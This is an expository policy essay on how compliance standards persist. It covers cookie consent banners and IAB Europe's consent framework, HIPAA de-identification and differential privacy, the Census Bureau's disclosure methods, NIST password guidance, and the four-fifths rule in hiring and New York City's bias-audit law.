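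Many platforms format this record according to the Transparency and Consent Framework. As *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) points out, the framework comes from IAB Europe, an association representing the online advertising industry. It numbers each participating company and each purpose for which a company might use data. Purpose 1 is storing information on the visitor's device, and purpose 7 is measuring how well advertisements perform. If a visitor agrees to only these two purposes, the platform writes 1000001 followed by seventeen zeros. It does the same for the list of companies, adds details such as the date and the platform's own number, and converts everything into a string of letters and digits.

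When a page has space for an advertisement, the website's advertising partners send the consent string to companies that may want to bid on the space. Each company's software looks up its own number and the purposes it needs in the string, then decides within a fraction of a second whether it may use the visitor's data. The string contains a yes or a no for each purpose, but nothing about how the banner obtained it, so a bidder can't tell whether the visitor saw a "reject" button.

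Hils, Woods and Böhme (2020), in *Measuring the Emergence of Consent Management on the Web*, estimated from 161 million automated page visits that adoption of consent management platforms doubled in the year to June 2019 and again in the following year. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, followed 11,364 European websites through web archives and found that the share using a platform rose from 11.6 percent in 2018 to 40.3 percent in 2024.

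Cookies Consent, a simple free tool, fell from 53 percent of websites with a consent platform in 2018 to 6 percent by 2024. By then Cookiebot had 24 percent and OneTrust 20 percent. Google's tool had at most 16 percent; the researchers could not always tell whether a site used it for consent or only to deal with ad blockers. Websites could evidently change vendors when they wanted to, but they kept asking for consent through banners.

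### How many banners were lawful

The first large measurements found that most banners did not meet basic legal conditions. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi, Veale and colleagues, 2020) examined the banners of five leading platforms on popular websites in the United Kingdom. Only 11.8 percent of the banners required an explicit act of consent, made refusing as easy as accepting, and had no boxes ticked in advance. In its experiment with 40 participants, removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised consent by about 23 percentage points. If the layout can change that many answers, a recorded "yes" is poor evidence of what a visitor wants.

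In *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?*, Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) examined consent strings and found that 141 of 1,426 websites using IAB Europe's framework recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. They tested 560 sites more closely and suspected at least one violation on 54 percent of them. On 27 sites, the banner recorded consent after the visitor had refused. A bidder would have received a properly formed string in each case. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a manual inspection of 300 consent notices on news sites, 297 of which used *dark patterns*, meaning designs that steer or trick people into a choice.

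Banners have improved since then. Dimova and colleagues followed 2,479 websites that had a banner throughout their study and found that the share offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 2.9 percent in 2018 to 30.7 percent in 2024. This measure is generous because it counts a "reject" option on any screen of the banner, whether or not the site obeys it. The method also found only about half of the banners that the team found by hand.

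Much of the improvement seems to have followed enforcement. On 31 December 2021 the French regulator, the CNIL, penalised Google and Meta for making it harder to refuse cookies than to accept them. By the researchers' measure, about 16 percent more French sites were compliant by March 2022, and another 22 percent by September. They saw no similar jump after the CNIL published its recommendations in 2020, or after its grace period ended in 2021. The campaign group noyb filed complaints in May 2021 about 500 websites that used OneTrust, and 42 percent had fixed the problems by August.

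Sites with their own banners improved at about the same time as sites that bought one, so Dimova and colleagues credit the website owners and say the platforms did little. They also credit regulators, which may reflect some bias because one of the researchers, Vincent Toubiana, works for the CNIL. Still, the timing in France is hard to explain without regulators. A vendor that lets its customers choose between a lawful banner and an unlawful one can sell to customers who want either, much like the vendor in Burnat and Davidson's model that does only the minimum its buyers accept.

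### The case against IAB Europe

Privacy campaigners also challenged the framework itself. In February 2022 the Belgian data protection authority decided that the consent string was personal data and that IAB Europe shared legal responsibility for it. The authority found several breaches of the GDPR, fined the association €250,000 and ordered it to produce a plan to correct them. IAB Europe appealed to the Market Court in Brussels, arguing that it only published a standard, and the court asked the EU Court of Justice for guidance.

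In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that the string is personal data when someone can link it to an identifier such as a device's internet address. It also held that an organisation that sets binding rules for such strings may be a *joint controller*, sharing legal responsibility with the companies that use them. That responsibility does not automatically extend to what advertisers later do with the data. In May 2025 the Market Court annulled the Belgian decision on procedural grounds, but it reached largely the same conclusion about the string and left the fine in place.

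In the American employment cases, judges increasingly accepted employers' own procedures as evidence of fairness. Here, by contrast, a regulator and two courts examined a compliance framework written by an industry body, IAB Europe, and found that body partly responsible for it. In 2023 IAB Europe changed the framework so that companies could no longer cite "legitimate interest" to personalise advertising without consent. But websites kept using the framework throughout the case, and the eventual ruling required corrections to it without requiring a different way of asking for consent.

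### Browser signals

People could instead set their tracking preference once in the browser, which would send it to every website they visit. Browser makers began adding such a setting, called Do Not Track, in 2011, before the GDPR. No general law required websites to obey it, and most ignored it. Advertisers objected more strongly after Microsoft decided in 2012 to switch it on by default. The W3C group working on the standard never got the industry to adopt it, and closed in January 2019.

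Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, sends a message very similar to Do Not Track's, but it has legal force in California. Businesses there must treat it as a request not to sell or share the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had failed to act on the signal. A California law passed in 2025 will require browsers to offer such a setting from January 2027. The two signals are about equally simple, so their different outcomes probably have more to do with the law than with the technology.

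European law generally requires consent for tracking, so a browser that sends "no" only confirms the default. Letting people say "yes" to a particular newspaper or purpose is harder. The European Commission proposed a way to do this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. Its Article 88a would have moved the cookie rules for personal data into the GDPR, and Article 88b would have required websites to respect choices that browsers send automatically. According to noyb, people could still have consented site by site, and media outlets would have been exempt.

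In a joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), strongly backed a legal solution to the spread of banners, citing the automated signals as an example. PPC Land, which covers the advertising business, reported that the member states' governments dropped Article 88b from their draft of 18 June 2026 after intense lobbying in which Google played a central role. Six days earlier, the European consumer organisation BEUC had written to ask them to keep the article (*Consumer concerns on Digital Omnibus*, 2026), and 19 campaign groups later repeated the request (Euractiv, *Simplification des bannières de cookies*).

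The governments agreed their final negotiating position on 21 October. It strikes out both articles (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Instead, it lists six purposes for which cookies would need no consent, such as measuring a site's audience, and would make sites wait four months after a refusal before asking again. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament could still restore the signal, but negotiations can't start until it adopts its own position, which is expected in February 2027 (KIberblick, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*).

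### Advertising revenue as a rival explanation

On the first of the four questions, consent banners fairly clearly involved a real early choice. P3P and Do Not Track both existed before 2018, and a 2009 EU directive had already mentioned browser settings as a possible way to express consent.

Adoption also reinforces the choice, because a website that joins IAB Europe's framework can send one string to hundreds of advertising companies, and a company that can read the string can work with every website that uses it. This effect closely resembles *r* in Arthur's model. Google strengthened it in January 2024, when it began requiring publishers that show its advertisements in much of Europe to use a certified platform that works with the framework.

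The evidence that a browser signal would be better is good but incomplete. The signal would spare people most of the repeated questions, and websites could not hide the "reject" button. Dimova and colleagues recommend it to make banners more uniform and enforcement easier. But P3P showed that websites will send or accept whatever code suits them if nobody checks, and most of the experience with a legally binding signal comes from American states, where the default is the opposite of Europe's. Nobody has yet shown how many Europeans would set the signal, or how much income websites would lose.

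Lock-in may not be the main reason consent banners have persisted. noyb, which campaigns against tracking, blames advertising revenue. It says that only about 3 to 10 percent of people want to be tracked, depending on the study, while manipulative banners get consent rates of up to 90 percent. noyb may have chosen striking figures, but even a much smaller gap would be worth a lot of money. According to noyb, Google argued in a lobbying paper that online advertising would come to a standstill without banners. That argument is about income and has little to do with the cost of rewriting software.

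If existing software and training were the main obstacle to change, websites would be slow to comply even with a clear legal order. If revenue were, they would resist the order beforehand but comply fairly quickly once it came. The French sites added "reject" buttons within months of the CNIL's penalties, and large consent platforms already recognise Global Privacy Control for American visitors. Revenue therefore seems to explain most of the persistence. The tooling probably contributed, because advertisers could use the string to claim they had consent, and governments could leave an existing system in place.

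Replacing consent banners is most like replacing the coal wagons. The change may well benefit society as a whole, but users would gain the time and privacy while companies would lose income. Dimova and colleagues searched a database of more than 2,000 national privacy cases and found 287 about cookies, or up to one in seven. Regulators might otherwise have spent some of that effort on more serious uses of data, although cookie cases are unusually easy to prove.

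### From privacy software to AI governance

Privacy vendors have since moved into AI. OneTrust began selling an AI governance product in 2023. TRUSTe, which had renamed itself TrustArc, brought back its old name for an AI certification in 2024. The IAPP, the main professional association for privacy staff, now also certifies AI governance professionals.

Much of the vendors' other software needed few changes, though the consent banner was of little use here. The GDPR requires most organisations to keep a register of how they use personal data, and software built for that register can also list AI systems. The GDPR also requires a *data protection impact assessment* before risky uses of data, which companies usually carry out with a questionnaire. With new questions, the same software can send an AI risk assessment to a system's owner, calculate a score and remind a manager to approve it.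 Supplier questionnaires are equally easy to adapt. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, encourages some of this reuse, because an organisation that must assess an AI system's effects on fundamental rights can build on its existing data protection assessment.

Reusing privacy tools for AI is often sensible, because a company can't test AI systems it doesn't know it runs, and many harmful uses of AI are also harmful uses of personal data. But a register designed for databases mainly records what data a system holds, why, for how long and who receives it. An employer could record all of this correctly for a hiring program that wrongly rejects qualified women. A supplier could also replace the program's model, and change whom it rejects, without changing anything in the register. To find such problems, somebody has to run the program on test cases and look at its decisions.

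A vendor could add a field for test results, and a company with a good register may find it easier to organise testing. An early choice is plausible, since companies could have given the work to their software testers or product safety engineers. Reinforcement is also plausible, since each completed register makes the privacy department's way of working easier to continue. But the products are only about three years old, and showing whether the questionnaires delay anything better would require comparing companies that started with privacy questionnaires with companies that started with testing.

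## Fixed rules for removing identifiers and changing passwords

European law left much of the consent banner's design to websites and their vendors, but two older sets of American rules are far more exact. The health-privacy rule lists the details that a hospital must delete from patients' records before it can share them freely, and federal password guidance gave organisations a formula for estimating password strength. This precision makes it easier to tell when a better method arrived and who kept using the old one.

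### Two ways to de-identify a health record

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main US law on medical privacy. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote a rule under it that restricts what hospitals, insurers and their contractors can do with patients' records. The restrictions end once the records are *de-identified*, and HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains the two ways to de-identify them.

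The *Safe Harbor* method requires a hospital to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, licence plates, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The last kind covers any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital can keep only the year from dates, and must put everyone over 89 into a single group, "90 or older". It can keep the first three digits of a ZIP code (the US postal code) if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify someone.

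Under *Expert Determination*, a person with suitable statistical experience decides that the risk of identification is "very small" and documents why. The expert must consider who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably get. HHS does not set a numerical threshold or require a specific method or qualification. An expert might delete some values, group ages into ranges or change values at random. Some experts certify data only for a limited time because computers improve and new public data appear, whereas the Safe Harbor list has no expiry date.

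HHS acknowledges that both methods leave some risk, but once either method has been used, the privacy rule no longer restricts the data at all.

### What the list leaves behind

Deleting names doesn't prevent *linkage*, which means matching the remaining details to a source that includes names. Before the privacy rule existed, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney obtained nameless insurance records of Massachusetts state employees. She compared the birth dates, sexes and ZIP codes with a voter list and found Governor William Weld's medical records.

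The Safe Harbor list protects fairly well against identifying people by birth date, sex and ZIP code. HHS cites estimates that full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half of US residents, while year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04 percent, which is still more than 100,000 people. A medical record also contains much more than those three facts.

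A three-digit ZIP area with 24,000 residents has about 12,000 women, of whom perhaps 150 were born in any one year. If one person in a thousand has a certain disease, a woman of that age who has it is probably the only one in the area. A neighbour who knows her age and diagnosis could find her record and read the rest of it. The hospital has removed all the listed fields, but the risk depends on the fields it kept and on what the neighbour already knows, and a fixed list of deletions can't limit either.

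Researchers have measured re-identification risk in different ways, so their numbers are easy to misuse. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98 percent of Americans in any dataset. That figure measures how distinctive people are when the data keeps a lot of detail, including detail that Safe Harbor removes. Kwok and Lafky (2011), in *Harder Than You Think*, compared about 15,000 hospital records that met the Safe Harbor standard with a commercial database and correctly identified two patients, or 0.013 percent. Sweeney and colleagues (2017) also used data redacted to that standard, from a study of pollution in Californian homes, and correctly named about a quarter of the participants they looked for. Their data described the homes in detail and came from two small communities.

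The last two results can both be right, because Safe Harbor seems to work well for ordinary hospital records against an attacker with an ordinary marketing database, and badly for small groups with unusual details. But a hospital following the list has no reason to find out which kind of data it has. HHS advises that knowing about re-identification studies does not by itself count as actual knowledge of a risk. This keeps the method simple, but it also means that new research does not automatically change what the list requires.

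### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy*, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn about a person from a published result, whatever else they know. Let D and D′ be *neighbouring* datasets, meaning that they are identical except that one of them includes one extra person. Let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result, with some randomness in it. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

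Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S].

Adding or removing any one person's data can raise or lower the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy.

Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many patients have a rare disease. The true number is 8 if Ann is one of them and 7 if she is not. The hospital adds a random whole number, which is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, with the probability halving at each step. This gives e^ε = 2, so ε is about 0.69.

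| Published number | Probability if Ann has the disease | Probability if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 8 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 9 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 10 | 1/12 | 1/24 |

Whether Ann is a patient changes the probability of any published number by at most a factor of two. If a snooper knows about all the other patients and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Ann is the eighth, seeing a published count of 8 raises that to 67 percent. It can't go higher, even if the snooper later buys another database.

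The noise that provides this guarantee also makes the published count wrong by 1.3 on average, which hardly matters for a count of 8,000 but matters a great deal for a count of 8. Each further release weakens the guarantee. If the hospital publishes the count twice with fresh noise, the factor rises from 2 to 4, and the snooper's confidence could rise from 50 percent to 80. Somebody therefore has to set a total ε and divide it among everything the organisation wants to publish.

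### Why health data still follows the list

Organisations don't have to report which method they use, so it is uncertain exactly how often they use Safe Harbor rather than Expert Determination. But Safe Harbor's list of identifiers has clearly shaped the tools. Doctors' free-text notes are the hardest records to clean, and *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) describes two decades of software for finding the listed identifiers in them. Shared competitions standardised how developers score this software. The curators of MIMIC-IV, a large hospital database, used Safe Harbor to prepare notes that AI researchers now use. *CURA* (2026), a method for predicting patients' risks, uses these notes.

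Each new tool and marked-up set of notes makes it easier for the next hospital to use the list, which is the kind of reinforcement Arthur's model requires. These tools and notes may also hide mistakes. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that a language model, given instructions written for one institution, found identifiers that both the usual software and the human answer key had missed, so a program can match such an answer key perfectly and still leak names.

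Newer software is not reliably better, though. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* cites a neural model that found only 39 percent of the names in a set of nursing notes, while older dictionary tools found 97 percent. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a review of language models used for de-identification, warns that mistakes can change clinical facts. A hospital that keeps its dictionary tool may be making a good choice.

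Differential privacy is also a poor substitute for much of what the list does. It works best for counts, averages and other statistics about many people, but a researcher training a model to read doctors' notes needs the notes themselves. HIPAA already lets an expert use differential privacy whenever it suits the data, and HHS's guidance includes random changes to values among the expert's options.

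There was a real choice early on, and the list has been reinforced since, but nobody has shown that differential privacy would be better for most of the records that hospitals share. The comparison with Expert Determination is more worrying, because an expert can notice the small community and the rare disease, but hiring one costs money and earns no extra legal protection. A hospital that chooses the list for this reason is taking the cheapest option that the law fully rewards, like the vendor in Burnat and Davidson's model, so it isn't locked in.

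### The Census Bureau changes method twice

The US Census Bureau also has a legal duty to keep people's answers confidential, but the law doesn't specify how. Its own standard, as archived in 2012, left room to change methods: it listed many example techniques, from rounding to random noise, and referred staff to a review board for advice.

From 1990 to 2010 the Bureau relied mainly on *swapping*, which exchanges some details between households. Its researchers then tested this protection by rebuilding a record for each of about 308 million people, using only the tables published from the 2010 census. Of these records, 46 percent exactly matched the confidential ones. With commercial data, the researchers could correctly name about 17 percent of the population. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that chance alone could explain many of the matches, but the results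 convinced the Bureau, which adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census.

The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau tried several defences and picked the one that kept the statistics most useful. The statistics were still less accurate than in 2010. Users could also see the errors for the first time, since those from swapping had been hidden, and demographers who had treated census figures as exact had to change how they worked. The Bureau tried to limit the damage by setting a high ε, 19.61 in total for the data that states use to draw electoral districts. But e^19.61 is more than 300 million, so the formal guarantee was very weak. People's protection came largely from the way the Bureau spread the noise across many tables.

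The method was used for only one census. On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned "noise infusion" at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Both must now prefer *coarsening*, such as rounding numbers or merging areas, and withhold figures only as a last resort. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that the ban also covers swapping and synthetic data, so the Bureau can't go back to what it did in 2010 either.

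Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters find the permitted methods more transparent and easier to understand. Critics answer that the confidentiality laws still apply, so the Bureau will have to publish less. *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), from APDU, an association of data users, gives the example of Kansas, where 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people. Accounts of an August meeting with Census officials differ. Hart's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) reported the officials' assurance that no data products would end. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026), citing attendees' notes, reported that officials conceded they could no longer publish some data they had released before. Both accounts could be true if the products continue with less detail.

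The delays are harder to dispute. In August the Bureau indefinitely postponed the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, and The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order. The Bureau expects to finish converting the survey by 2029. The ban may do little harm to some other statistics. BEA had planned to start adding noise to its figures on new foreign investment in the summer of 2026 but had to switch to rounding and grouping, which it says lets it publish more data while protecting companies.

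Users' attachment to exact-looking numbers made the 2020 change unpopular, but the Bureau was able to make it anyway because it ran the census, employed the specialists and could test its own data. The same concentration of control let the Department of Commerce reverse the change with one order. The ban is much more rigid than the standard it replaced. If somebody finds a better way to add noise, the Bureau will need a new order before it can use it.

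### A formula for strong passwords

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes security guidance for US federal agencies that many other organisations copy. NIST manager Bill Burr drafted its password advice in 2003, and NIST published it in 2004. Burr had little data on how people choose passwords, so he offered a rule of thumb for measuring strength in *bits*, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. The first character counted for 4 bits and the next seven for 2 each, so an eight-character password had 18 bits. A rule requiring capitals and non-letters added 6 more.

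The rule probably added far less than the 6 bits that a security manager could claim for it (enough to make a password 64 times as hard to guess). People meet such rules in predictable ways, with a capital at the start and a digit or exclamation mark at the end, and attackers try those patterns first.

Forced password changes go back at least to 1985, when federal guidance called for passwords to have a maximum lifetime. The 2004 document then limited the chance that an attacker would guess a password during its lifetime, and organisations could easily meet that limit by shortening the lifetime. Many settled on 90 days.

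Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested whether regular password changes keep out an attacker who knows an old password. They obtained scrambled passwords from more than 10,000 defunct accounts at the University of North Carolina, whose owners had been required to change their passwords every three months. After cracking as many as they could, they had old and new passwords for over 7,700 accounts. They wrote a program that took a user's old password and tried likely changes to it, such as raising a number by one. For 17 percent of accounts, it found the next password within five guesses, few enough to try on many login pages. When the program could test guesses at full speed against the scrambled new password, it broke 41 percent within about three seconds.

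Password expiry is meant to shut out anyone who has stolen the old password, and in the study it often failed to do so. It did slow the attacker down in the other cases, so the study alone doesn't prove that expiry is useless. The case against expiry also depends on NIST's explanation that users who expect to change a password soon tend to pick a weaker one.

NIST reversed its advice in June 2017. It said organisations "should not" require periodic password changes unless there was evidence that the password had been stolen, and should not demand mixtures of character types. In NIST's terminology "should not" discourages a practice without prohibiting it, so an organisation could keep its 90-day rule and still claim to conform. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) prohibits both practices by changing the wording to "shall not". It also requires passwords to be checked against a list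 of common and stolen ones, and to have at least 15 characters when they are the only protection.

### How long the old password rules lasted

*Measuring Website Password Creation Policies At Scale* (Alroomi and Li, 2023) used a program to try to open accounts on a million popular websites in December 2021, four and a half years after NIST's 2017 reversal. The program inferred the password rules of 20,119 sites from the passwords they accepted. The rules on 42.1 percent of those sites fitted NIST's 2004 guidance, while 30.8 percent fitted the 2017 version and 16.7 percent fitted the advice from 1985.

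Alroomi and Li see this as evidence that old recommendations persist, but they also note that a site can fit a guideline without its owner having read it. Some of their other results suggest neglect. For each type of character, more than 80 percent of the sites had no requirement, as NIST now advises. But about 12 percent accepted single-character passwords, and 88 percent accepted passwords known from earlier thefts. The most common minimum length was five characters. Alroomi and Li checked 500 of the sites with that minimum by hand and found that 85 percent ran on Shopify, a shopping platform whose default minimum was five. Shopify could have corrected thousands of sites by changing that default.

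The program only opened new accounts, so it could not detect whether passwords expired. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024) provides the best count of expiry rules, based on the published policies of 135 institutions. Of these, 27 percent required all users to change their passwords regularly, another 10 percent required it of some users, and 13 percent only recommended it. Half of the institutions were therefore still requiring or recommending regular changes seven years after NIST advised against them and 14 years after the North Carolina study.

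Some of them knew about NIST's advice and ignored it, but others may not have heard that it had changed. In *Clarify recommendations about password expiration*, a public comment on NIST's draft, Hickford (2024) wrote that many security professionals he had worked with still believed NIST recommended expiry. This is only one person's experience, but it is consistent with the numbers.

Audits probably made some organisations keep password expiry when their security staff wanted to drop it. The payment card industry's security standard, which shops must follow to accept cards, required password changes every 90 days. Its 2022 version still does for accounts protected only by a password, unless the company continuously analyses the security of each account. When Microsoft removed expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019, it explained that if it recommended 60 days, a company with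 better defences and no expiry would lose marks in an audit and might have to adopt the worse policy. Nobody seems to have counted how many audit schemes still require expiry, so it is hard to say how much of the delay they caused.

### Who could correct the copies

An administrator can turn off password expiry by changing a setting, and users welcome the change, so lock-in through retraining or rewriting software can't explain much of the delay. The remaining obstacle is mostly fear of blame. A manager who drops the rule has to defend the decision to an auditor and will look careless if a theft follows, while nobody gets into trouble for the hours that staff spend inventing new passwords. The evidence against password expiry is stronger than the evidence against QWERTY, because the researchers who undermined expiry were not selling a replacement, and the body that had issued the original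 advice agreed with them.

NIST could rewrite its guidance at any time, but outside the federal government it had no power over the universities, auditors and software makers who had copied it. Many had copied the number of days into their own policies with no link to the source, so correcting the guidance did not update those policies. By contrast, if HHS changed the Safe Harbor list, every hospital would have to follow, and the makers of de-identification software would quickly adapt. But HHS would have to go through formal rulemaking, and it has shown little interest in doing so. Its 2012 guidance, as the legal news site Mondaq noted, clarified the rule without changing it. The original list is still in force more than two decades after hospitals first had to comply, so the copies have not outlived it.

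Rules like these have a good defence. A rural clinic with no statistician can follow the Safe Harbor list, and an inspector can check the result in an afternoon. If the clinic had to hire an expert for each request, it might share nothing, and researchers would lose data about rural patients. If it tried differential privacy instead, it might choose an ε so large that the mathematical guarantee would mean very little. Kwok and Lafky re-identified two patients in 15,000, which suggests that, for ordinary records, the simple rule protects privacy well for what it costs.

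The defence is weaker for the old password rules, which were just as easy to check but burdened users and did little to stop attackers. NIST replaced them with rules that are also simple and just as easy to audit, such as a minimum of 15 characters and a ban on routine expiry. An organisation whose policy had said "follow NIST's current guidance" instead of "change passwords every 90 days" would have had the correction in 2017.

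## The four-fifths rule in hiring and AI bias audits

Like NIST's password rules, the four-fifths rule for hiring spread by copying. Four US agencies adopted it in 1978, programmers later wrote it into software, and New York City's law on hiring algorithms is based on the same calculation. In 2026 federal agencies began to withdraw the original rule, which raises the question of how much the copies depend on it.

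### The guidelines of 1978

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with the jobs, and both excluded black workers at a higher rate than white workers. The Court held that Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, prohibits such barriers even if the employer does not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discriminatory effect *disparate impact* or *adverse impact*.

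Almost every hiring test favours some group at least slightly, so enforcement agencies needed a way to decide which differences to pursue. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, joined the Departments of Labor and Justice and the Civil Service Commission in issuing the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, an investigator calculates what people now usually call the *impact ratio*:

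impact ratio of a group = selection rate of that group / selection rate of the group selected most often.

If an employer hires 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. The agencies generally treated a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. An employer below that threshold had to change the procedure or *validate* it, which usually meant producing a study showing that it predicted job performance or tested a representative part of the work.

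The agencies put several caveats in the same paragraph as the rule. A smaller difference could still count as adverse impact if it was significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer had discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference might not count if it was based on small numbers and was not statistically significant, or if a special recruitment drive had brought in unusual applicants. When an employer had too few applicants for a reliable answer, investigators could look at a longer period or at the same test's results elsewhere.

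In 1979, the agencies published questions and answers that included an example of a hiring policy that passes the four-fifths rule but should not. Suppose an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, and this excludes 10 percent of Hispanic applicants and 4 percent of everyone else. The selection rates are 90 and 96 percent, so the ratio is 0.94. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies wrote that they would treat this as adverse impact.

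In two 1977 cases, one about jury selection and the other about hiring teachers, the Supreme Court compared the number of people selected with the number expected by chance, and treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspicious. The agencies could have used this method, but they preferred a ratio, a rule of thumb that California had used in state guidelines in 1972 and that was simple enough for a personnel manager to work out on paper.

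### What the ratio misses

The ratio does not account for the number of applicants. Suppose an employer selects 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, so the rule flags the employer, although the gap is only about half a *standard error*, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. With five places to fill, the employer could not have passed, because three to two is the most even split possible.

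Now suppose that a much larger employer's software selects 10,000 of 20,000 men and 9,000 of 20,000 women. The ratio is 0.90, which passes comfortably. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

√(0.475 × 0.525 × (1/20,000 + 1/20,000)) ≈ 0.005,

where 0.475 is the selection rate for everyone together. The actual difference is 0.05, or ten standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a billion billion tries. If the software had selected women at the same rate as men, another 1,000 women would have gone through.

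Many employers are between these extremes. If two groups of fifty applicants each have the same 20 percent chance of selection, the ratio of their selection rates will fall below 0.8 roughly half the time by luck alone.

A test of statistical significance avoids these two mistakes but can flag trivial gaps when samples are large. With two million applicants of each sex, selection rates of 50.0 and 49.9 percent would differ by two standard errors, and few people would call that a serious injustice. An analyst therefore needs to know both how large the gap is and how much of it chance could explain. The agencies asked for both in the caveats they issued with the rule in 1978.

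Federal courts also accepted evidence other than the ratio, so plaintiffs were never limited to the four-fifths rule. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), an appeals court reviewed the Boston police department's hair drug test for officers. About 99 percent of black officers and more than 99 percent of white officers passed, so the ratio was close to 1. But the department had tested thousands of people over eight years, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference in failures. The court ruled that the officers had shown a disparate impact and rejected the city's argument that the gap was too small to matter.

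Neither calculation measures whether a hiring tool identifies people who can do the job. An employer who picked applicants by lottery would have an impact ratio near 1 in the long run without learning anything about their ability. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows (2026) writes that the lasting question for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Answering that question takes a validation study, which costs far more than calculating an impact ratio.

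### The rule as a software metric

*The Four-Fifths Rule Is Not Disparate Impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) argued that AI researchers had mistaken one part of a legal procedure for the whole. Researchers had turned the rule into a metric, named it "disparate impact" and built it into popular fairness toolkits, dropping most of the legal context.

A disparate-impact case has three steps, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The four-fifths rule helps only with the first step, where it is just one kind of evidence, so a hiring program can be lawful with a ratio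 of 0.7 or unlawful with a ratio of 0.9.

A developer who mistakes the metric for the law could also break the law by trying to raise the ratio. The easiest way to raise it is to lower the passing score for one group, but the same 1991 law bans employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

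Watkins and her co-authors argue convincingly that the metric misrepresents the law. They did not measure how often the metric has led developers to release a worse product, and some developers who compute the ratio might otherwise have checked nothing.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. The city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023 after two rounds of public comment and two delays. Employers may use an *automated employment decision tool* for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers jobs in the city and remote jobs that report to an office there.

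The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, wrote a narrow definition of these tools. A program that scores or ranks applicants counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers could therefore use the same program on similar applicants, and only one would need an audit. An employer can avoid the law's requirements by deciding that recruiters should give the score no more weight than an interview.

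For tools that select applicants or sort them into classes, the auditor calculates the impact ratio much as a federal investigator would. Many tools produce a score instead, and for these the department chose to treat a score above the median for the whole sample as selection. The auditor divides each group's *scoring rate*, the share of its members who score above that median, by the highest group's rate.

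The median may be far from the score an applicant needs to get a job. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 100 applicants with the highest scores, and 70 of them are men, the selection rates are 7 percent for men and 3 percent for women, a ratio of 0.43. The audit could report no disparity even though women who apply are less than half as likely as men to get an interview.

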